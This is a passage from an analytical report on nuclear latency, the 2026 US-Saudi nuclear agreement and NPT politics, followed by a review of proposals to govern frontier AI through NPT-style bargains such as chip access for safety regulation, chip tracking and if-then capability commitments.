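Twenty-one countries developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons, according to Miller, who cites a dataset compiled by Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach. Fifteen of these countries had nuclear energy programmes: Argentina, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Czechoslovakia, Germany, Iran, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Romania, South Korea, Sweden, Taiwan and Yugoslavia.

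Whether 15 out of 21 is a lot depends on how many countries had energy programmes. By Miller's lists, 33 countries had one at some point up to 2009 and never acquired a weapon. Fifteen of those 33, or 45%, developed enrichment or reprocessing. Of the roughly 150 other countries without weapons, only six did, or 4%. The comparison is rough, but the gap is far wider than any Miller found between countries with and without reactors when he looked at weapons programmes.

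Much of the gap has explanations unrelated to weapons. A country with nuclear power stations needs enriched fuel and has to manage its used fuel, so it has civil reasons to build enrichment and reprocessing plants. The Netherlands, for example, enriches uranium because it hosts part of Urenco, a commercial supplier. Rich industrial countries are also more likely to build both reactors and fuel plants, and the comparison doesn't control for wealth.

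The count is also a poor measure of how close each country is to a bomb. Sweden is on the list, although it never built the reprocessing plant its weapons planners wanted, so the data must include small facilities. Taiwan is also on the list, decades after American pressure ended its weapons work. The 21 countries have each had some such facility at some time, and many would need years to make a weapon today.

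### What governments gain by staying close to a bomb

Some researchers think latency is useful even if a country never builds a weapon. Miller cites work by Fuhrmann and Tkach, Ariel Levite, Vipin Narang and Tristan Volpe for the claim that it may give a government more bargaining power or deter military threats. A government can bargain by hinting that it will move closer to a weapon unless it gets aid, protection or better terms of trade. It can also deter an enemy that thinks an attack would push the government into building a bomb.

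Hedging means deliberately maintaining latency to keep the option of building weapons later. Narang argues that governments hedge partly to avoid the consequences of open proliferation, such as sanctions, a rival starting its own weapons programme and the expense of an arsenal. Levite found that states that halt a weapons programme often hedge so that they can restart it. Latency alone does not prove hedging, because a Dutch enrichment plant can look much the same from outside as one built by a government that wants a weapon option.

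Iran's experience counts against the idea that latency is safe. Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025 because, they said, it was getting too close to a weapon, so latency did not deter the attack and probably helped to provoke it. Nobody has bombed Japan or Germany over their fuel plants, but they have powerful allies and have given their neighbours less reason for alarm. Governments that seek latency for security tend to be in danger already, so it is hard to tell whether latency raises or lowers the risk of attack.

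The bargaining argument also has a practical difficulty. A country that wants concessions for holding back must persuade others both that it might go ahead and that it will stop once it gets them. The promise to stop becomes harder to believe as the country builds more. *Atomic Inducements* (Volpe, 2017), which considers the problem for the countries offering aid, concludes that their offers are likely to work only at the earliest stage, before the other country has plants that are difficult or expensive to give up. Volpe thought such offers could work for Saudi Arabia or Jordan, but not for Japan or South Korea.

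He also warns of moral hazard. If the United States pays countries not to enrich uranium, others may show an interest in enrichment in order to be paid.

### Is latency a failure of restraint or a result of it?

Miller accepts that latency may be a weak form of proliferation, but he considers it much less harmful than acquiring weapons. A country with an enrichment plant and no weapons can't start a nuclear war, deliberately or by accident. He also argues that detection and the threat of sanctions kept many countries with latency from building weapons.

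His point about harm is sound, but latency also weakens the restraints he relies on. In the earlier inequality, B > d × e × C, an enrichment plant raises B, the net value of a bomb, because the remaining work costs less. It also lowers d, the chance that others find out in time, because they have less time to do so. So a latent country that stays peaceful for thirty years either didn't want a bomb or was held back by weaker restraints than those on a country that only imports fuel.

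The claim that restraints produced latency is harder to test. It fits South Korea and Taiwan, which began weapons programmes and stopped under pressure. It doesn't obviously fit Belgium or Canada, which, according to the data Miller uses, neither explored nor pursued weapons. Iran is the most awkward case, because Miller credited outside pressure in 2017 with keeping it from the bomb, but by 2025 it had enough 60% enriched uranium for about ten weapons. A study that counts only bombs would show no change between those dates.

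### A reactor market with other leaders

The restraints also depend on who sells the reactors. Daniel Poneman, a former US deputy energy secretary whom Miller quotes, noted in 2017 that American vendors had won only four export sales among the 60 reactors then under construction. This comparison somewhat understates the American position, because the 60 included reactors that countries were building for themselves. But Westinghouse, one of the largest American exporters, filed for bankruptcy that March, and Miller judged that Russia had become the dominant seller.

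American firms are still not among the leading exporters of nuclear power technology. PBS's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn* places China, France, Russia and South Korea in that group. Saudi Arabia sought bids for its first two power reactors from one company in each of those countries, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that campaigns for tighter controls. Westinghouse now belongs to two Canadian companies. The United States is also trying to rebuild its fuel industry and has put about $3 billion into enrichment, an American official said in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*.

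Competition among suppliers weakens a threat to cut off supplies, because the customer can go elsewhere. Suppose a complete cut-off would cost a country $10 billion, while changing suppliers would cost it $2 billion. If the country thinks there is an even chance that another supplier will step in, the expected damage falls from $10 billion to $6 billion. Before the sale, the customer can also ask each bidder to drop conditions that another bidder doesn't impose. Miller cites Eliza Gheorghe, and Sungyeol Choi and Il Soon Hwang, who argue that such competition can set off a "race to the bottom" in export standards. In 1975, for example, West Germany sold Brazil enrichment technology that the United States had refused to supply.

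Miller cites the same researchers as evidence that the rules have worked. The two claims are compatible, because governments set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group partly to stop sellers from competing on safeguards. China is the best example of a seller that changed. Miller quotes Evan Medeiros, a specialist on Chinese policy, who says that after China joined the group in 2004, it exported less weapons-related technology, less often and to fewer places. It still sells nuclear technology to Pakistan. When Miller wrote, Russia had no recent history of exporting enrichment or reprocessing technology.

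In 2011 the group also tightened its rules on those exports, with members agreeing to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to countries that have the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, or an equivalent arrangement with the IAEA. The rule isn't binding, but Russia and China are both members, so a country with neither arrangement shouldn't be able to buy an enrichment plant from them.

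Miller expected China to become stricter as it grew more powerful, following Matthew Kroenig's argument that strong states lose most when others get the bomb. By the same reasoning, Russia might become more permissive as it declined. In September 2026 both voted against reporting Iran to the Security Council, which fits the prediction for Russia but not for China. But the vote concerned a US adversary, so it is weak evidence about what either country will export.

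Even if American reactors no longer give Washington much leverage, it can still threaten to withhold trade, access to banks, military aid or protection. Miller thinks these threats could replace the leverage that came from nuclear supply. South Korea's decision to give up its French reprocessing plant suggests that they can, since the possible loss of American troops probably mattered more than the possible loss of reactors.

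### The dispute over the gold standard

American governments have tried to stop the spread of enrichment more directly, by asking buyers to renounce it. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that the main suppliers stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to any country that didn't already have it, but the suppliers could not agree. The Obama administration turned instead to deals with individual countries. A buyer of American nuclear technology that accepts what officials called the "gold standard" promises never to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel. The promise is written into a 123 agreement, which Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires before American firms can sell reactors abroad.

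The United Arab Emirates made the promise in 2009, and Taiwan also made it. Volpe reports that the United States found it hard to persuade Vietnam, Jordan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia to do the same.

Miller thinks the United States should stop asking reactor buyers to promise not to enrich uranium. A buyer that dislikes the promise can go to Russia, which doesn't require it, and the United States then loses the sale and the influence that comes with it. He would rather the United States sell the reactor first and discourage enrichment later through diplomacy and the threat of sanctions. His Belfer Center brief makes the same recommendation as part of a case for reviving American nuclear exports.

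A written promise not to enrich uranium has advantages over quiet pressure. The NPT doesn't clearly forbid a declared enrichment plant, so a government that builds one can claim to be using its rights, as Iran did. If the government has renounced enrichment, any such plant is a breach, and nobody has to prove what the plant is for. A government that refuses to make the promise also shows that it wants to keep an option that a country running a few light water reactors hardly needs, although this doesn't show that it wants a bomb.

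Miller's advice also depends on American governments' willingness to apply pressure after the sale, when a dispute would put contracts and jobs at risk. The waivers for India and Pakistan give reason to doubt that willingness. But a promise does not restrain countries that refuse to make it. The best approach may be Volpe's, which is to offer newcomers much more in return for the promise while they have nothing to give up.

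Saudi Arabia seemed a good candidate for such an offer. Its talks with the United States lasted more than a decade and stalled over enrichment and inspections, roughly as Miller would predict. They ended in 2026 with an agreement that contains neither condition Washington had asked for.

### The American agreement with Saudi Arabia

The two energy ministers signed the agreement on 20 and 22 July 2026. It lasts about 30 years and would let Saudi Arabia buy American reactors, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars, according to Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026). The Arms Control Association, which has read the text, says the agreement provides a path to uranium enrichment of up to 20%.

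The United States and Saudi Arabia will first spend two years studying whether enriching uranium in Saudi Arabia makes commercial sense. If it does, an American company could build and run the plant as a "black box", without giving Saudi staff access to the technology. If it doesn't, Saudi Arabia may not enrich uranium alone or with other partners for ten years, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why Seoul may not get the Saudi nuclear exception*. It would be free to do so after that, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026). Two side letters remain secret, and the Arms Control Association expects them to contain more about enrichment.

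The terms differ widely from those the United States agreed with two other partners:

| Partner | Uranium enrichment | Reprocessing of used fuel |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates (2009) | Renounced | Renounced |
| South Korea (current agreement) | Below 20%, with written American consent | With American consent |
| Saudi Arabia (2026) | Up to 20%, after a two-year joint study | Possible under the agreement |

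The 20% limit is about four times the enrichment level ordinary power reactors need, and uranium at that level has already had most of the enrichment work required to reach weapons grade. The size of the enrichment plant also matters. Saudi Arabia plans two reactors of 1,400 megawatts each. Based on the fuel use given earlier for a large reactor, a plant supplying both would need a capacity of about 409,000 separative work units a year, four to seven times the estimated capacity of Iran's centrifuges before the 2025 strikes. In theory, such a plant could turn natural uranium into enough material for an implosion weapon in less than five days. American negotiators wanted the 2015 agreement with Iran to keep that time at about a year.

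A plant big enough to fuel two power stations is big enough to make a bomb's worth of material very quickly, whoever owns it. With a black box, the protection comes from American control of the site. Davenport points out that it is unclear how Washington would stop knowledge from leaking or secure the plant in a war. War is a realistic concern. *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*, from the Congressional Research Service, mentions missile and rocket attacks on Saudi energy sites that American officials attribute to Iran or groups it backs.

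The inspections are narrower than usual because the agreement doesn't require the Additional Protocol, which 144 states have ratified. Instead, a separate safeguards agreement lets IAEA inspectors visit "covered sites", where the United States and Saudi Arabia work together, at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there. This is useful at those sites but, unlike the Protocol, doesn't help inspectors find undeclared ones. A plant built without American help would fall only under the ordinary safeguards agreement that Saudi Arabia negotiated in 2024.

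It is debatable whether the deal breaks the suppliers' 2011 rule. American officials could say their safeguards agreement is an acceptable equivalent, since the IAEA's board has to approve it and the agency's inspectors will carry it out. The Arms Control Association says the administration's published assessment of the proliferation risk doesn't address the question.

Alex Bollfrass, whose archival research on intelligence conflicts with Miller's, called the agreement "a revolutionary new approach" in Associated Press' *US and Saudi Arabia sign new nuclear agreement* (2026), because the United States was willing to transfer highly sensitive technology without the usual oversight. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that the United States would not make any agreement that risked proliferation. As a senator, Rubio had written a bill with the Democrat Edward Markey that would have required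 both the Additional Protocol and a promise not to enrich or reprocess.

The official case for the agreement is mainly commercial and strategic. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises more exports and jobs along with high nonproliferation standards. Mike Waltz, the ambassador to the United Nations, said that Washington wanted Gulf countries to buy from the United States rather than China or Russia. This resembles Miller's argument for staying in the market, but he proposed leaving out a promise not to enrich and then working quietly against enrichment, whereas this agreement offers to help with it. The United States had never before supplied enrichment technology under a 123 agreement.

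The threat to buy reactors elsewhere was real. The threat was weaker for enrichment, because Russia and China could not have supplied a plant without the Additional Protocol unless they ignored or reinterpreted the 2011 rule. They might have done so, but in this case it was the United States, which had pushed for the rule, that relaxed the conditions.

Saudi Arabia has been unusually open about keeping open the option of building a nuclear weapon. It belongs to the NPT, has no plant that can make weapon material, and denies wanting a bomb. But in 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that if Iran developed one, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". Saudi Arabia's civil case for enrichment is weak, because it has no power reactor yet and a joint report by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency found that some of its uranium would be "severely uneconomic" to mine.

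The deal's future is also uncertain. President Trump has said that Saudi Arabia won't enrich uranium, although the text allows for it. He has also said that everything depends on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel, which the text doesn't mention. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December, expected the agreement to come into force later that month. To block it, Congress would have needed a two-thirds majority to override a presidential veto. The Democrats won both chambers in November, so the next Congress could still make the agreement difficult to carry out.

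### South Korea's request

South Korea has a stronger civil case for enrichment but has got less. It runs 26 reactors and needs fuel for about 40, including those in its export projects. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea launches interagency team for U.S. talks on civil uranium enrichment* (2026), it wants standing approval from the United States to enrich uranium to low levels and reprocess used fuel. After a summit in October 2025, the United States said it would support a process leading to both.

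By July 2026 the working-level talks were well behind expectations, according to Newspim's *난항 겪는 '한·미 원자력 협상'* (2026). That autumn an American official still saw opportunities to cooperate on enrichment and reprocessing, but said many issues remained.

South Korea wants to own and operate its plants, whereas the Saudi plant would be under American control. Chung Bum-jin, a nuclear engineer at Kyung Hee University, thinks Washington is also reluctant to help a commercial rival. Public opinion is another obstacle. About seven in ten South Koreans tell pollsters they want their country to have nuclear weapons. Jun Bong-geun, president of the Korean Nuclear Policy Society, says this makes American officials fear that South Korea could turn to weapons at any moment. He advises politicians to tone down talk of nuclear weapons if they want the request to look peaceful.

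Comparing the two countries casts some doubt on the idea that latency itself brings bargaining power. Saudi Arabia got the better offer even though it has no relevant plants and South Korea is much closer to being able to build a bomb. Jun argues that Saudi Arabia can credibly threaten to turn to China or Russia and has a new reactor market to offer, while South Korea has already built its reactors and depends on its alliance with the United States. If so, competition between suppliers gave Saudi Arabia more leverage than nuclear expertise gave South Korea. Two countries are too few to settle the matter, and American officials may simply worry more about a plant they wouldn't control.

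The Saudi terms could still spread. Thomas Countryman, who led the previous American negotiations with South Korea, says the United States made no exceptions in its 123 agreements for 50 years and has now made it easier for other suppliers to make exceptions for their friends. He slightly overstates the contrast, because earlier American agreements with India, Argentina and Brazil didn't require the Additional Protocol either. His argument is stronger on enrichment. If Russia or China offered a friendly country an enrichment plant under similar inspections, American objections would be less persuasive than before.

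### The 2026 treaty conference

NPT members review the treaty about every five years and adopt a final document only if all of them agree. The four-week 2026 conference in New York ended on 22 May without one. It was the third failure in a row, and members last agreed on a document in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

Accounts differ on why the NPT Review Conference ended without consensus. Jiji Press points to disagreements over nuclear disarmament. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran and argues that these conferences shouldn't focus on regional disputes. According to Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash*, the United States accused Iran of breaking its obligations and keeping inspectors out of bombed plants, while Iran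 accused the United States of obstructing the talks.

Negotiators had already cut a lot from the text to make agreement easier. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) describes a late draft that no longer mentioned Iran's "non-compliance" or expressed concern about North Korea's nuclear programme. The draft said only that Iran must never develop nuclear weapons, and even that was still in dispute.

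The effect on reactor sales is probably small. The treaty stays in force without a final document, and exporters agree their conditions in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, not at these conferences. The failures of 2015 and 2022 led no member to leave. But a supplier that wants to punish a customer for breaking the rules needs other suppliers to agree that the rules were broken, and the treaty's members could not agree on this even about Iran. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found the members still divided over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses.

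## Proposals to trade access to AI for limits on its use

Several writers have proposed a bargain for AI like the one in the NPT. They are mainly concerned with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which companies train on huge numbers of specialised chips. They worry, among other things, that AI could help people make biological weapons and that people could lose control of AI systems.

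### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024), who used to work at OpenAI, proposes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies. He modelled the proposal on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and work together to keep high-risk systems away from non-members.

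The regulation would be fairly narrow. Members would require each frontier model to be tested for specific dangerous capabilities before its release. If a model had any of these capabilities, common rules would determine whether and how its developer could release it. The agreement wouldn't cover models without them, which each government could treat as it liked. Regulators would identify the developers by tracking which companies use the most computing power, so most AI work would never involve an inspector.

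The countries that gain most from AI would pay for the benefits given to recipients, who could choose from subsidised use of frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training, and cash. O'Keefe thinks the offer has to be generous, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions, and partly because some people in poorer countries feel that the IAEA's aid programmes never delivered what they promised.

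But a more generous offer is also easier to abuse. A country could join, collect chips or a model's weights (the trained parameters that make it work), and then leave with them. O'Keefe acknowledges this danger and says that benefits must be useful to the recipient without rewarding it for breaking the agreement, but he leaves open how to design them. A supplier can cancel a subscription in a day, but cash that has been spent and weights that have been copied are hard to get back.

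A central organisation would write the safety standards, and governments would put them into their own laws. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, and members would also review one another, as they do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Powerful members would also use their intelligence services to check compliance. A government that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software.

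That penalty could work against countries that buy chips, but it would hardly work against the United States, whose companies design the best ones. O'Keefe admits that his scheme works best if private companies develop most frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith. But a government may regulate a national champion leniently, or build frontier systems itself for military reasons. The NPT is similarly unequal, but its five nuclear powers at least promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

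### The Secure Chips Agreement

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes dividing the governance of AI between two institutions, as governments did for nuclear energy (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2024). An International AI Agency would set standards and check compliance. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant.

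The agency would have two tasks, like the IAEA. It would promote frontier AI and help countries get access to it, while ensuring, as far as it could, that nobody developed it unsafely. Academics, companies, the Pope and the UN Secretary-General called for something similar in 2023, but Belfield thinks nobody worked out a substantive proposal at the time.

In his own version, oversight would start lightly, with the agency comparing what companies promised in their published safety policies with what they did. Later it would monitor data centres remotely, and eventually inspectors might visit the largest ones to check whether anyone had tampered with the chips. He expects this to be slow, because the IAEA had no model agreement for its wider inspections until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

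The chip agreement would be stricter than the rules on early nuclear trade. As soon as it began to restrict sales, it would cover a buyer's whole industry, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules have done only since 1992. A country would need an approved system for regulating all its frontier AI before it could import many chips. If it stopped complying, it would get no new chips until it complied again.

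He thinks the threat would work because there are so few sellers. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an advanced AI chip depend on between one and three companies. The main companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country would struggle to stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. The rules would affect few buyers, since he estimates that only about one chip in 400,000 is an advanced AI chip.

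The sellers would have to know where their chips had gone. Belfield proposes a register of sales, which could begin with reports from only six companies, backed up by random audits. He argues that auditors needn't check every chip, because anyone training a frontier model in secret would have to divert a great many. If a share s of a company's registered chips is missing, the chance that n random checks find at least one gap is

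1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If a company has diverted 5% of its chips, auditors have a 95% chance of catching it with 60 checks. They need about 3,000 checks for the same chance if it has diverted only 0.1%.

Chips could also report where they are. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go out and back, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

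A server can check where a chip is by timing its reply. If the server is in Europe and the chip has been smuggled to China, 8,000 kilometres away, the reply can't arrive in less than 53 milliseconds. The check should therefore be easier than Belfield suggests, since he writes that the chip would answer only a few microseconds late. The check assumes that nobody has copied the chip's secret key to another machine. It also shows only where a chip is, and a chip in the right building may still be training a forbidden model.

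The two proposals compare with the nuclear bargain as follows:

| | What members get | What they promise | Who checks | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Peaceful nuclear technology | No nuclear weapons, for all but five members | The IAEA | Referral to the UN Security Council, and possibly a cut-off by suppliers |
| Chips for Peace | Chips, models, training or cash | Regulation of frontier AI, and no high-risk exports to non-members | A central organisation, other members and national intelligence | Expulsion, and loss of frontier chips and software |
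| Secure Chips Agreement | The right to import advanced chips in quantity | Approved regulation of frontier AI, and tracking of chips | An International AI Agency | No new advanced chips until the country complies |

Belfield acknowledges that restrictions encourage smuggling, home-grown chip industries and training methods that need less computing power. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent having to earn access, as many governments resent the NPT's special treatment of the five nuclear powers. He expects China to stay out at first, but argues that his plan would still be friendlier to China than an export ban because it offers a way to regain access to the chips. The plan also assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous numbers of chips in a few visible places, and he accepts that it would make much less sense if they didn't.

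### Chips, models and safety techniques

Both proposals depend on having something to offer that other countries want. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, describe three things a supplier could share: the resources needed to develop AI, access to finished models, and the money that AI earns. They note that the supplier could make any of these conditional on joining an international safety agreement.

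Computing power is the most flexible resource to share. A recipient can use it to train its own model, adapt someone else's or run an application for farmers. That flexibility attracts governments that don't want to depend on foreign AI, but it also makes computing power the hardest resource to limit to safe uses. A donor could give chips, subsidise their purchase, or pay for time on machines in a data centre elsewhere. Dennis and colleagues point out that a provider of cloud computing can adjust or withdraw access whenever it needs to. This makes rented computing much better than donated chips for enforcing a bargain, but it also means that a government that wants technological independence will prefer to own the chips.

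Access to models is safer to give but may be worth less in a negotiation. By January 2025 people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, though not in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. A government has little reason to accept inspections in exchange for a product its citizens can already buy. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could make a more tempting offer by sharing money or giving other governments monitored access to cutting-edge private models. That access would be valuable because nobody else could supply it, but those models may also have the most dangerous capabilities.

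Some countries have more urgent needs than chips or models. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% were online in 2023. A government there might reasonably prefer cables and electricity. Those would also be low-risk to provide, but the supplier couldn't easily threaten to take them away once they were built. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI's current path could exclude billions of people from its benefits.

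Sharing technology can also make competition worse, as Dennis and colleagues explain. Suppose a country that is behind in AI has a 10% chance of winning a race worth $100 billion, and taking part costs $8 billion. Its expected gain is $2 billion, so it should accept $5 billion to stay out. If the leader then shares technology that doubles the country's chance of winning, its expected gain rises to $12 billion, and $5 billion is no longer enough. Sharing money doesn't have this effect unless the recipient spends it on the race.

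Recipients also worry that a supplier could use the benefits to force them into unrelated concessions, or break its promises once they rely on it. Dennis and colleagues think accepting the offer could leave a country more vulnerable than refusing it. Iran's loss of American reactor fuel after its revolution suggests that this risk is worth taking seriously.

Help with safety techniques is a different kind of offer, because the supplier may gain from it even if the recipient promises nothing. The nuclear precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from using a weapon without authorisation. The United States had reason to want good locks on Soviet weapons, since an unauthorised launch would have been a disaster for both countries.

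The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has studied when the United States managed to share nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and when it failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review by the peace researcher Sophia Hatz, reports his finding that the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides mattered most. Engineers from both countries have to work closely together to share a complex safety device, and each side risks revealing sensitive information about its own weapons. Sharing a simpler device presumably requires them to reveal less.

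This is discouraging for AI, where the safety methods are complex and the countries that most need to cooperate trust each other least. A technique that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is more useful for almost any purpose. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) raises this problem and suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical help and instead talk to China about procedures for managing risk and reporting incidents. It also recommends starting early, because the history of the nuclear locks suggests that experts who already know each other find it easier to cooperate later.

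### What the United States has asked of its customers

American export rules already determine who gets advanced AI chips, so they are the nearest thing to a working version of these proposals. The most ambitious was the Biden administration's diffusion rule, which covered chips and the storage of advanced model weights worldwide. It divided countries into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It placed almost no restrictions on close allies, barred chip sales to countries under an arms embargo, including China and Russia, and set intermediate limits for most others. The Trump administration wanted something simpler and withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before it was due to take effect.

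The diffusion rule's three groups of countries looked a little like the Secure Chips Agreement, but a country's group depended mainly on its relations with the United States. Under Belfield's scheme, a country could earn access by regulating its AI industry and letting inspectors confirm that it had done so. A close US ally with no AI safety law would have done better under the diffusion rule.

The Gulf states are a useful test because they have money for large data centres but are not among America's closest allies. In July 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, advised the US government to keep building secure data centres with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. CNAS (2025) wanted safeguards to stop either country overtaking the American lead in computing power. It also recommended helping partners get useful AI applications, so that they would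 want less frontier computing of their own. This resembles the nuclear practice of selling a country reactor fuel so that it won't build an enrichment plant, although CNAS also had the commercial and strategic aim of making the United States the preferred partner.

More countries have since joined American arrangements. In January 2026 Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led AI framework within 48 hours of each other. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) calls this "the most consequential diplomatic story of the modern age". That is a large claim for a few months' evidence, but the two countries' decisions do suggest that access to AI can bring governments with poor relations into the same agreement.

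The United States has mostly refused China access to advanced AI chips. It began restricting sales in October 2022, mainly to slow a rival. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let the chip company Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. That payment is a commercial condition and doesn't limit how the customers use the chips.

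The diffusion rule, the safeguards CNAS proposed for the Gulf and the payment on sales to China all deal with who may have the chips, how secure they are or who profits from them. None makes access depend on whether the buyer tests its models for dangerous capabilities or agrees not to build certain systems, whereas buyers of American reactors under a 123 agreement must promise to use them peacefully. Tracking chips and securing data centres would still be useful groundwork, because a supplier can't enforce limits on the use of chips it has lost.

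### Objections to the nuclear model

Many critics think AI is too different from nuclear technology for a bargain modelled on the nuclear one to work. Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero made this case in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2024. In Hatz's summary, they argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses across the economy, and private companies and other non-state actors play a large part in developing it. Other critics add that AI is digital and hard to detect, that it changes quickly and unpredictably, and that governments don't agree on how dangerous it is.

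Belfield answers several of these objections. He says that testing will provide the evidence governments need to agree on the risks, and that training a frontier model is a very physical process that requires expensive chips and as much electricity as a city. He also rejects the claim that the IAEA has failed.

His reply about physical equipment is right for training, but not once a model is trained. A finished model is a file, and once its developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run it. Hatz reports that Girish Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling chips, concede that this has no direct nuclear equivalent and could undermine controls on hardware. They add that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. Mauricio Baker, who studied how governments verified nuclear arms control, however, thinks checks on AI could become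 about as manageable as those on nuclear arms if governments focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance.

These proposals also face a political objection, because China could easily see an AI agreement led by the United States and enforced with American chips as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. In 1946 the United States turned the Acheson-Lilienthal report's idea of international control into a formal offer, the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think it did so because it saw the plan that way. They argue that the NPT became possible only later, when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

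Hatz accepts most of the differences between nuclear technology and AI but defends comparing them. She reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and found that many don't depend on the two technologies being alike. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe competition between states, and others use nuclear history as a warning. She also thinks the radical plans of the 1940s make it easier to discuss radical plans now. If a nuclear policy would fail for AI because the technologies differ, she considers that a useful lesson too.

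This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but a weaker one of Chips for Peace or the Secure Chips Agreement. Both copy a mechanism, so they can work only if AI chips resemble nuclear material in the ways that made the mechanism work. Her sample also favours the comparison, because she left out works that discussed it without engaging enough with a nuclear case and works that made no recommendations for AI. A work that simply argued that the analogy was useless would probably not be among the 43.

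### Limits triggered by test results

In a summary of their blog series, Hatz and a co-author also give three reasons why Atoms for Peace in particular would be hard to repeat with AI. First, AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material, and nobody can yet reliably verify that an advanced system is safe. Second, competition makes it hard for the leading countries and companies to promise convincingly that they will put safety first. Third, withholding chips may deepen the division between rival blocs and provoke the race it was supposed to prevent.

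The first of these is probably the most serious for any bargain. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is enriched to 5%, for reactor fuel, or to 93%, for bombs. But the same AI model may help one biologist design a vaccine and another make a pathogen more dangerous, and no single number distinguishes the two uses.

Hatz and her co-author would therefore limit dangerous capabilities directly, through what they call if-then commitments. Governments or developers agree in advance on a capability that would be dangerous, a test for it, and what they will do if a model passes the test. Until then, development can continue. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen until it has safeguards that reliably prevent this.

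Such a commitment doesn't depend on who owns the chips, so China and the United States could make the same one. It is also easier to accept in advance, when a developer doesn't yet know whether its own model or a competitor's will trigger it first. And nobody would have to give up the ordinary uses of AI, which are much more varied than those of enriched uranium.

Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is much harder than counting fuel assemblies in a nuclear inspection, because a test can miss a capability the model has. If a model fails a dangerous task in 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be almost 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a user who can try thousands of times may succeed fairly often. The model may also do better after further training or with better tools.

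In practice the alternative is closer to the chip proposals than it first appears. O'Keefe also wants tests for dangerous capabilities to decide which models need special rules. Belfield uses the amount of computing in a training run as a stand-in for those capabilities, with a typical threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, because governments often discover what a model can do only after its developer has trained it. Governments could use the amount of computing to choose which models to test, then use the results to decide what to do about them.

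The proposals differ most over what happens when a developer breaks a promise. O'Keefe and Belfield would cut off its supply of chips. Belfield reports that sixteen AI companies promised to publish policies on what they would do at different levels of risk. But a company that has promised to hold back a risky model loses most by keeping that promise when the model is especially capable and competitors are close behind. Unless the law requires it to keep the promise, or an outsider can withhold something it needs, it may decide that the test showing the model to be risky was wrong.

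## Which of the nuclear conditions hold for AI

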